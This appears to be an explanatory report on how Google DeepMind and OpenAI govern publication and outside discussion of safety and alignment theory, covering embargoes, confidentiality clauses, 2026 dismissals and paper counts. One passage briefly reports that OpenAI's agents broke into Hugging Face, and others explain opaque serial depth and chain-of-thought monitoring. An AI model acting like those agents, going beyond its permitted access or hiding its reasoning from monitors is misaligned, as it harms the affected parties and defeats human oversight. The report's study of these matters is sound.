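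Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now be as willing to release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She may be right, but she was speaking as an outsider, and an embargo on strategic generative AI wouldn't obviously apply to AlphaFold.

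### The company's defence

DeepMind defended the new process as a help to its researchers, who would find out early which work they could publish and so not waste months on a paper that reviewers would refuse. It also said it still published hundreds of papers a year. According to Nolan, DeepMind said it was committed to publication and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

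Knowing early whether a result can be published helps in some kinds of work. An engineer trying to make Gemini cheaper to run knows from the start that the method will be valuable to competitors, and can decide whether to spend a year on something she may never publish. A theorist often doesn't know what she will find. She may try to prove that a scheme is safe and instead prove that it isn't, and a reviewer who would have approved the first result may hesitate over the second.

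Early decisions also make refusals even harder to count, because a manager can discourage a topic before anyone writes a paper.

The figure of hundreds of papers is weak evidence about any small field. A laboratory that normally publishes 400 papers a year, ten of them on alignment theory, could refuse all ten and still publish 390. The figure does show that the company hadn't stopped publishing, contrary to the impression some of the coverage gave.

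### Was alignment theory "strategic"?

Google DeepMind has not published a definition of "strategic", and no known account shows that its reviewers applied the word to alignment theory or to safety research in general. The reported examples would not cover a proof about debate or off switches. ITdaily wrote that researchers could not publish papers that revealed secrets about Gemini, and Nolan mentions product weaknesses and commercially valuable techniques.

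Google DeepMind's releases after April 2025 are better evidence of its policy than the policy's wording. That June, two of its researchers published the prover-estimator theorem with Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute. This rules out a blanket ban on publishing alignment theory. It doesn't quite rule out an embargo, because the researchers might have finished the paper in December 2024 and waited. But if the company had considered the theorem strategic, it probably wouldn't have let its staff develop it with someone at a government institute, who would have known the result from the start.

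The safety team published other work too. Shah lists a post on the company's approach to AGI safety and security, dated 5 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story. About 30 staff members signed the paper behind it, which sets out a plan rather than theorems. Posts on monitoring models for deceptive behaviour followed in July.

The team had also published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool meant to pick out understandable concepts inside a model. The paper appears in Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a list of the company's safety papers. The team announced that it was giving such research lower priority. The company allowed this to be published even though it was unflattering and could help a competitor decide where to put its own researchers. The case doesn't contradict the reports about Gemini, because the tool wasn't a product. The work was also experimental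 rather than theoretical.

The approvals are more likely than the embargo to cause problems for theorists. In the reports, only the embargo is tied to strategic papers. If every paper needs several approvals, a theory paper could avoid the six-month embargo and still need every reviewer's approval, and each extra veto raises the chance that a harmless paper gets blocked. Nobody outside the company knows how many people have to approve a theory paper or how long they usually take.

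### A company that is careful with its words

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spoke to 80,000 Hours for almost three hours without discussing the approval process or the embargo. Wiblin says the interview was recorded on 4 December 2025, eight months after the Financial Times report. Shah's silence on the rules is only weak evidence that they weren't bothering his team, since a current employee of a cautious company has good reasons not to bring them up.

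Shah meant his remark that Google is paranoid about its public statements largely as praise. His example was the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Critics called it weak, partly because it never used the word "commit". Shah thought it was a more accurate guide to what the company would do than Anthropic's early policy, which made firm commitments that Anthropic later toned down. Shah is also careful with his own wording. When Wiblin asked what else the company was "committing" to do, he changed the word to "planning".

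This caution can keep information from the public even when nobody objects to releasing it. Google DeepMind issues a frontier safety report with each major new model, recording its judgement that the model is safe to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the report for Gemini 3 Pro hid inconvenient facts. One complaint, as Shah remembered it, was that the company had relied on a test of hacking ability without giving the numbers. Shah answered that the test was robust enough to show the model was below the danger threshold, but that the team was still changing it. He said that if the company published the details, its next report would need a whole section explaining why the old and new results weren't comparable.

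Wiblin suggested that a cynic would find this awfully convenient. Shah's explanation is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one, and Shah would rather have outside auditors look at the examples and how the company graded them. He also said that a test is good enough for internal decisions well before it is good enough for a paper. That delay is separate from publication review, so someone who measured only the time between a result and its publication would blame the reviewers for delays that the researchers had chosen.

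Shah said that papers let outsiders understand a test and build on it, and that he wanted to continue publishing them "where we can". The qualification suggests there are limits, but he didn't say what they were.

His most interesting example for theory is a paper he expected to be public before the interview was. It explains how to calculate a model's "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the number of reasoning steps a model can take one after another without writing anything down. A Transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and a later layer can't pass information back to an earlier one except through the words the model writes. A model with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 layers' worth of sequential work without writing anything. If it writes 1,000 words or word fragments, it can do up to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layers' worth, but part of its reasoning then has to pass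 through text that people can read. A monitor can learn more from that text when the opaque serial depth is lower.

The paper is closer to alignment theory than most of the team's work, because its main contribution is a definition and a way to calculate the quantity it defines. It also concerns the architecture of generative AI models, where one would expect an embargo on strategic papers to apply. A company might keep the number of layers in its newest model secret, but anyone can use the method on a model whose design is public. Shah spoke of the coming publication as routine and didn't sound as if he expected opposition, though he could have been wrong about the date and didn't say how long approval had taken.

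### After the 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 the people most closely associated with the stricter rules left their posts. Dean, who had told staff in 2023 to hold off on sharing their work, left Google to start a company. Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory when the Financial Times described the embargo, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took charge of daily operations, which he runs from California, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

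*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said the laboratory was losing some of its independence from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The spokesperson didn't mention publication rules, and autonomy in choosing what to study doesn't necessarily include the freedom to publish the results.

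DeepMind has reasons both to relax its publication rules and to tighten them. Tom Hurd, the founder of the data firm Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind had lost staff to rivals while its rules were tighter. His researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who care about research. That would be a reason to relax them, although the staff Nolan interviewed mostly talked about money, morale and Google's position in the race. But a company that has fallen behind has more to fear from helping its competitors, and it would not gain much credit by being the only one to open up. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026) said that AI companies in general were keeping private research they might once have shared.

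As of October 2026, there was no public sign that Kavukcuoglu had changed the embargo or the number of approvals. Google's concession that month on its lifetime ban on criticism was unrelated to the review of papers.

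## May company researchers discuss unfinished ideas with outsiders?

By the time a theorist's paper is approved, she has tried out conjectures on friends, shared half-finished drafts and replied to strangers in forum comments. Publication review covers little of this, but her confidentiality duty can cover nearly all of it. The known disputes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind over what staff may tell outsiders involved people who worked on security, model monitoring and other subjects outside alignment theory. No public account describes either company punishing someone for discussing a proof.

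### Before there is a paper

Much of the research on debate passed through channels that a publication reviewer would not normally see, such as comments on drafts, a private document and replies under a forum post.

Early comments can save a lot of time. Suppose the imaginary off-switch theorist is trying to repair her guarantee, and 70% of her ideas have a fatal flaw that one particular outside expert would notice in an afternoon. Without the expert, she needs three months to develop an idea far enough to find out whether it works. She has to try 1/0.3, or about 3.3, ideas on average before one succeeds, which takes ten months. If she can describe each idea to the expert first, she needs about three months and a few afternoons. A company that approved every finished paper on the day it arrived would not give her back the other seven months. (A colleague with the same knowledge would do just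 as well, if the company has one.)

Approval doesn't cover conversations about the paper either. At a conference, someone may ask the theorist whether her proof works under a weaker assumption. Perhaps she tried that and it failed for an instructive reason, but she left this out of the paper, so the reviewers never approved its release. Read literally, a duty to keep all non-public information secret forbids her to answer, even though the answer is harmless.

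Many theorists probably do discuss unfinished ideas with outsiders. Scott Aaronson, who worked with OpenAI, expected to take unfinished questions away with him. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he had already identified a few open problems in complexity theory motivated by AI safety, and that he hoped to recruit students to work on such problems. But Aaronson was an academic on a temporary arrangement, so he may have had more freedom than an ordinary employee, and a general question about complexity reveals little about a product.

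### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which former employees said could be worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left that April, gave up his equity to avoid signing. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He still had a duty of confidentiality, so he could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he wasn't free to reveal confidential facts that might have persuaded others.

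The ban on criticism could have affected theorists too. Suppose one of them left OpenAI for a university and refereed a paper from the company. If she wrote that the paper's main assumption was unrealistic, a strict lawyer could call that criticism of her former employer. There is no public record of this happening.

After the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was changing it. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released most of them from the ban on criticism but not from confidentiality.

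In an open letter the following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The agreements may be part of the reason. In response to the letter, OpenAI said that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

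*OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows employees to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy, and prohibits retaliation against them. They may also report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI justifies this restriction by citing the importance of its technology to US national security.

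A theorist who asks an outsider whether her half-proved lemma is true doesn't fit either category. She isn't reporting a danger or a breach of the law, and the lemma probably isn't a trade secret. The policy's announcement doesn't mention such exchanges.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document

In April 2024, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, though Izmailov had since moved to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

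According to Aschenbrenner's later account, relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason for his firing was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, a report on the 2026 dismissals, says that he shared it with three outside researchers and considered it benign.

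But Aschenbrenner believed he was fired for another reason. He had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to OpenAI's board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before his dismissal, interviewers questioned him at length about his views on safety and security. They also asked about the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company and what he had done when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Mowshowitz regards the questions as evidence that OpenAI treated raising concerns as a threat. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that the security memo was why he was fired instead of warned.

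OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his separation from the company, and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The two sides therefore disagree about why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. He doesn't deny sharing a document, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it contained anything confidential without seeing it. His account of what the company told him in private is also hard for them to judge.

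The case is about security and planning for advanced AI, not alignment theory, but a theorist gets early criticism the same way, by sending a rough document to a few knowledgeable people. She would also worry about the six months that passed before Aschenbrenner faced any consequences for sharing his document. A colleague who saw him share it might reasonably have concluded in that time that the company allowed it.

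### The proposal to keep reasoning readable

The 2026 dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang also began with exchanges between OpenAI staff and outside researchers. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Balesni and Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a 2025 paper arguing that AI companies should keep this text readable for monitors. Co-authors included Wang and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

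By the summer of 2026, employees of several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Such a model would have greater "opaque serial depth", a term used in Google DeepMind's paper on the subject. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

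Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal by August. It called for companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the text.

The proposal concerned model monitoring and policy, and it contained no theorem. But the work was conceptual and improved as people at different organisations read each other's drafts, so it is closer to the ordinary practice of alignment theory than most of the cases known from inside AI companies.

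Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry, with Korbak as its main technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

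### The leak investigation

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff it was looking for the source of the leak.

Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which Signal deletes automatically after a set time. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

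The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals that day, so the meetings may have taken place slightly earlier. The letter the researchers published on 8 October and OpenAI's reply the next day both put the dismissals in the previous week, which fits either possibility.

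OpenAI hasn't published its case against each person. The second column of the table lists the reasons the researchers say they heard.

| Researcher | Reason reported by the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the sole reason |
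| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The company had no problem with the access itself |

Balesni and Korbak both say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The setting does help protect messages from thieves, but it also prevents an employer from checking afterwards what somebody said, so an innocent researcher who deletes her messages loses the best evidence that she kept the company's secrets.

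Wang's case differs most from the others because it concerns something she read rather than something she told an outsider. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026) says that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and reported this within minutes. OpenAI said it didn't mind the access, but that remark doesn't explain what it did object to.

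### Agreed and disputed facts

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that Korbak worked with METR on the company's behalf, or that staff used Signal, which OpenAI hadn't approved.

They disagree about whether the three mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source for The Information's article and did not know who was. They added that they had no reason to leak the story, because it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denies being the source.

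OpenAI said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations, but it has not said publicly what any of them were. A company can have good legal reasons for not disclosing this, but outsiders cannot check the accusations without knowing what they are.

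The sides also describe the rules differently. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies". The researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Both accounts could be right, because a general rule on sensitive information can be clear before anyone has decided how it applies to an outside investigator who needs to read internal logs.

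Why OpenAI dismissed the researchers is the hardest question to settle. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. OpenAI denies this and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued that the reasons the researchers reported were probably pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The leak investigation could explain the timing without any plan to silence critics. Investigators looking for one leaker could have questioned the three together, found a different fault with each, and recommended dismissing them all at once. That wouldn't make the faults serious enough to justify dismissal.

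The researchers' earlier public remarks somewhat support OpenAI's denial. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, while at OpenAI, had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes both posts. OpenAI evidently tolerated strong public criticism for a while, but its attitude may have changed in September.

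### Reported fear among colleagues

Korbak said he and the other two were hearing from colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is on one side of the dispute, and no named current employee has confirmed his claim. Mowshowitz noticed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case at all. Their silence could be due to fear or to ordinary caution about discussing a personnel matter while journalists are asking questions. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

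The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with such organisations. They wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" now leads to dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

Unclear rules can stop useful conversations even when the risk of punishment is small. Suppose a theorist expects an outside expert's comments on her draft to save her three weeks of work, and thinks losing her job would set her back by 100 weeks. Sending the draft is worthwhile for her only if the chance of dismissal is below 3%. She would send it if she put the risk at 1%, but not if two dismissals she can't explain raised her estimate to 5%, even if the written policy hadn't changed. She also has no reason to count the time her idea might save people elsewhere, so she may stay silent even when the conversation would be well worth the risk for the field as a whole.

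A strict rule can do less damage than a vague one. If a company forbids any mention of unreleased designs but explicitly permits all discussion of idealised models, a theorist knows she can safely share a lemma about them, and even a severe penalty for leaking a design hardly matters to her.

When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October 2026, it said employees should share information with them, apart from certain categories such as model architectures. That rule would let a theorist show METR a general definition of opaque serial depth, but not the layer-by-layer description of an unreleased model needed to calculate it. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

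On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. Full answers would settle several disputed points, but a letter from individual members can't compel a company to give them.

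### Lifetime bans on criticism at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, some Google DeepMind employees in Britain discovered that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. The clause became widely known on 21 October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google "for the duration of my life".

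Andreas Kirsch, who had left over the same issue, posted the wording from his own agreement that day. He said it contained no exception for whistleblowing reports that the law protects. He had complained about it in a formal disclosure in September, and he said nothing changed.

Liguori's interview prompted current employees to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action from the company. According to NDTV, one of them said the public "deserves to know" about the harms of AI and often had no other way to find out. Both resignations were about military work, and the protest was about warnings to the public, so neither is direct evidence about theory.

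On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" made its change for new hires, so it is unclear whether the change came before or after the protest. Employees on existing contracts have only the executive's 30 October message to rely on. They want Google to amend those contracts for legal certainty, which a message to staff may not provide.

Workers in Britain already have some protection under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which overrides contract clauses that would block a protected disclosure. According to International Business Times, a disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a criminal offence, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety. The law sets stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling the employer.

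Whether a theorist's disclosure is protected depends largely on whether anyone uses the scheme she criticises. Suppose she proves that an oversight scheme fails, and she knows that Google relies on it to control a system that could hurt people. Her information might well tend to show a danger to health or safety. If the scheme exists only in papers, she would have trouble naming any danger. If she only thinks that her former employer's research plan is naive, that is an opinion about strategy and probably isn't protected at all, although it may be the most useful thing she could tell a student choosing a topic.

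The clause wouldn't stop a current employee from showing an unfinished lemma to a friend at a university, since sharing a lemma isn't criticism of Google. Her separate duty of confidentiality might stop her, and Google's concessions did not cover that duty.

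## Has published theoretical safety work slowed or changed?

Even before reporters described Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules, alignment theory was a small part of the safety research that AI companies published. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by subject and put only two in the category nearest to pure theory. Work published since then gives no clear sign that Google DeepMind's theory output has fallen. OpenAI published so little theory to begin with that a fall there would be hard to see.

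### Eighty papers

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of safety research the companies were likely to leave for others to fund. They read through the company websites and searched a public archive for titles with certain safety terms. They counted papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that a company had published on its own website or whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. Each paper also had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident.

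| Category | Papers | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test models for dangerous abilities |
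| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Explain, measure or reduce a model's tendency to gather power |
| Honest AI | 3 | Get models to report what they have learned to be true |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example through formal proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms | 1 | Build misaligned models on purpose, in order to study them |
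| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from AI systems that interact |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the damage that a misaligned model can do |

The companies didn't all work on the same things. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers and suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do. (Their heading for the same category gives 19 papers. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which had missed some papers because of a coding error.)

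"Safety by design" includes agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation exactly. The category has only two papers, but that count understates the amount of theory because each paper went into a single category. A theorem about debate would count as work on human feedback, alongside experiments on making chatbots more helpful. If every paper on power-seeking, honesty and safety by design were theoretical, theory would make up 8 of the 80 papers, or 10%, plus any debate papers. The true share is probably lower, since some of those eight are likely to be experiments.

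Delaney and colleagues also asked why a company would pay for each kind of research. Safety by design did badly on all three of their tests because it attracts little public attention, regulators can't easily require it, and it seems unlikely to make current products more useful. They expected it to progress slowly without outside money. These weak incentives could explain the shortage of theory even if publication reviewers aren't strict, though they may be.

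The study's count is incomplete. In *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum discussion of the study, a commenter who knew the field wrote that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. One of the study's authors replied that most of the missing papers had neither the search terms in their titles nor a link from the company's website. Theory papers with abstract titles could also have been missed this way. The study covers a single period of two and a half years and doesn't compare its start with its end, so the totals can't show whether theory was growing or shrinking.

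### Counts that cover more years

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that came out between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors from five companies and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

They found some evidence that the number of public papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024. The fall was broad but particularly steep at Google DeepMind (they counted Google and DeepMind together under this name). They mention two possible reasons for this. The company may have been withholding papers from competitors, or it may have been shifting its focus from research to a product, Gemini. In the first case, reviewers would be approving a smaller share of papers, while in the second, staff would be writing fewer.

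Since the fall was broad, publication rules at one company can explain only part of it. Suppose the universities' output fell by 10% and a company's by 40%. Something that affected everyone could account for the first 10 points, which leaves about 30 that call for an explanation specific to the company. (These figures are invented.)

The study is a poor guide to alignment theory, though. Except for research on the OpenAI and Anthropic websites, it included only papers with a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. A proof about an idealised machine and its off switch may well use none of them. The data also end in March 2025, just before the news of Google DeepMind's embargo, so they don't cover what happened afterwards.

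Strauss and colleagues complain that companies prioritize "theoretical research", by which they mean research on models in isolation rather than in everyday use. Most of that research is experimental, so the complaint doesn't show that companies favor theorists.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* covers the years up to 2025 but uses a cruder method. Finke gave a language model the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers and asked it how likely each was to be about safety. By this measure, the share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

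A rising share of safety papers doesn't have to mean more safety research. The share also rises when a company publishes less of its other work, which can make the company look more devoted to safety. If a company publishes 10 safety papers and 90 others, safety makes up 10% of the total. If it then withholds half of the others to protect its products, safety makes up 10 of 55, or 18%. A commenter raised much the same problem, pointing out that the companies publish little of the research that improves their best models.

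Finke also said that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand and he gave no names or subjects, but it is useful because most of the other complaints about the company's rules come from people outside its safety team.

### Theory papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither of the longer counts separates out theory, so a list of titles is more useful. The list below includes a paper if its main contribution is a definition, a theorem or a conceptual argument about making AI systems pursue intended goals, and if at least one author worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google DeepMind at the time. It leaves out forum posts and papers whose main results are experiments. The entries are well-known examples, and a full search would add to them. Delaney and colleagues discuss four of them, those by Farquhar,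 Kenton, Ngo and Krakovna with their co-authors.

| First public | Paper | Company | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *AI safety via debate* | OpenAI | Shows which questions a weak judge could settle by watching a debate |
| 2022 | Farquhar, Carey and Everitt | DeepMind | Designs agents that respect limits instead of pursuing a goal at any cost |
| 2022 | Kenton and colleagues, *Discovering Agents* | DeepMind | Defines an agent formally |
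| 2022 | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | OpenAI | Asks whether older arguments about power-seeking apply to today's kind of AI |
| 2023 | Krakovna and Kramár | DeepMind | Argues that power-seeking tendencies can survive training |
| 2023 | *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | Google DeepMind | Shows how an honest debater can win with limited computing power |
| 2025 | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Google DeepMind, with the UK AI Security Institute | Proposes a way round arguments whose flaw nobody can find |
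| Late 2025 or 2026 | The paper on opaque serial depth | Google DeepMind | Defines how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down |

*Discovering Agents* is a good example of theoretical safety work, and its definition of an agent reveals no product secrets. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A chess program would choose different moves if the rules changed and it had the chance to learn them, but a rock rolls downhill whatever the effects.

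Four of the eight papers came out before 2023, two between 2023 and March 2025, and two after that. The number of Google DeepMind papers did not visibly drop after the 2023 merger or after April 2025. None of its listed papers is from 2024, but the gap between its two debate papers was shorter than earlier gaps in that line of research. OpenAI has no listed papers after 2022, but it had only two before then.

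Counts this small can't show much. Suppose a company publishes an average of two theory papers a year, at random times. Even if nothing changes, it will publish one or none in about 41% of years. If strict rules cut the average to one a year, that figure rises to about 74%. A single year with one paper or none is therefore weak evidence of a change, because it is less than twice as likely under the strict rules as under the old ones.

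The list also covers some years more thoroughly than others. Half of its entries come from a study that covered only January 2022 to July 2024, so 2022 and 2023 may look productive mainly because somebody searched those years carefully. A few people also account for much of the list. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote all three debate papers, so when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, that line of theory moved with him. His move would have changed both companies' totals even if neither had any publication rules.

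A longer and more even list would still not show what caused a change. The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, the race to match ChatGPT, the arrival of models worth experimenting on and the stricter rules all came within about two years. Researchers could compare the companies with universities, which saw the same new models arrive but did not have the same reviewers. If, for example, universities went from 40 theory papers a year to 50, the same rate of growth would take a company from 4 to 5. A company that fell to 3 instead would be two papers short. Even then, the comparison would not show whether the company had refused to publish those two papers or its researchers had never written them.

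### "There just isn't that much"

An online exchange in 2025 began with a remark by Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes him as saying he had seen more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. Someone asked what was stopping OpenAI from publishing more.

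In this exchange, Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk. He added that the unpublished work was usually practical and that "there just isn't that much xrisk stuff, period". He said he had never met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks, but he thought people had little incentive to do it. In his account, OpenAI rewarded staff more for getting things into its products than for writing papers, and it encouraged safety research that also made models more capable.

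A theorist whose proofs do neither would fare badly under those incentives even if every reviewer liked her work. A manager who wanted her to be promoted might suggest that she work on another topic.

After Steven Adler, the former employee who had met such resistance, replied with his own experience, Gao qualified his answer. Gao said that, from what people he trusted had told him, OpenAI had probably blocked someone from publishing about existential risk in "a bunch of cases", and that he had been lucky so far. He also expected to get fewer promotions and less respect for ignoring the incentives.

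After that qualification, the two men mostly agree. Both think that OpenAI blocked or discouraged some work, and Gao's point about incentives still stands. But neither said how many papers were involved, and Gao's knowledge of the blocked ones is second-hand. They were also discussing existential risk research in general, much of which is experimental, so the exchange doesn't show how reviewers treated theoretical work. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who said that the Superalignment team, which lasted until May 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

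### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, belonged to that team and is the theorist whose time at OpenAI is best documented. He went there on leave in 2022 and stayed for two years. In an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he recalled that the alignment team was most excited about debate when it recruited him. It wanted to know whether famous theorems about weak verifiers and powerful provers could help people get the truth out of a superhuman AI. He said an obvious difficulty was that such theorems need a precise mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one.

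His best-known result from those years is a way to mark text so that its maker can later recognise it. This is theory, but it is meant more to counter cheating and propaganda than to make AI pursue intended goals.

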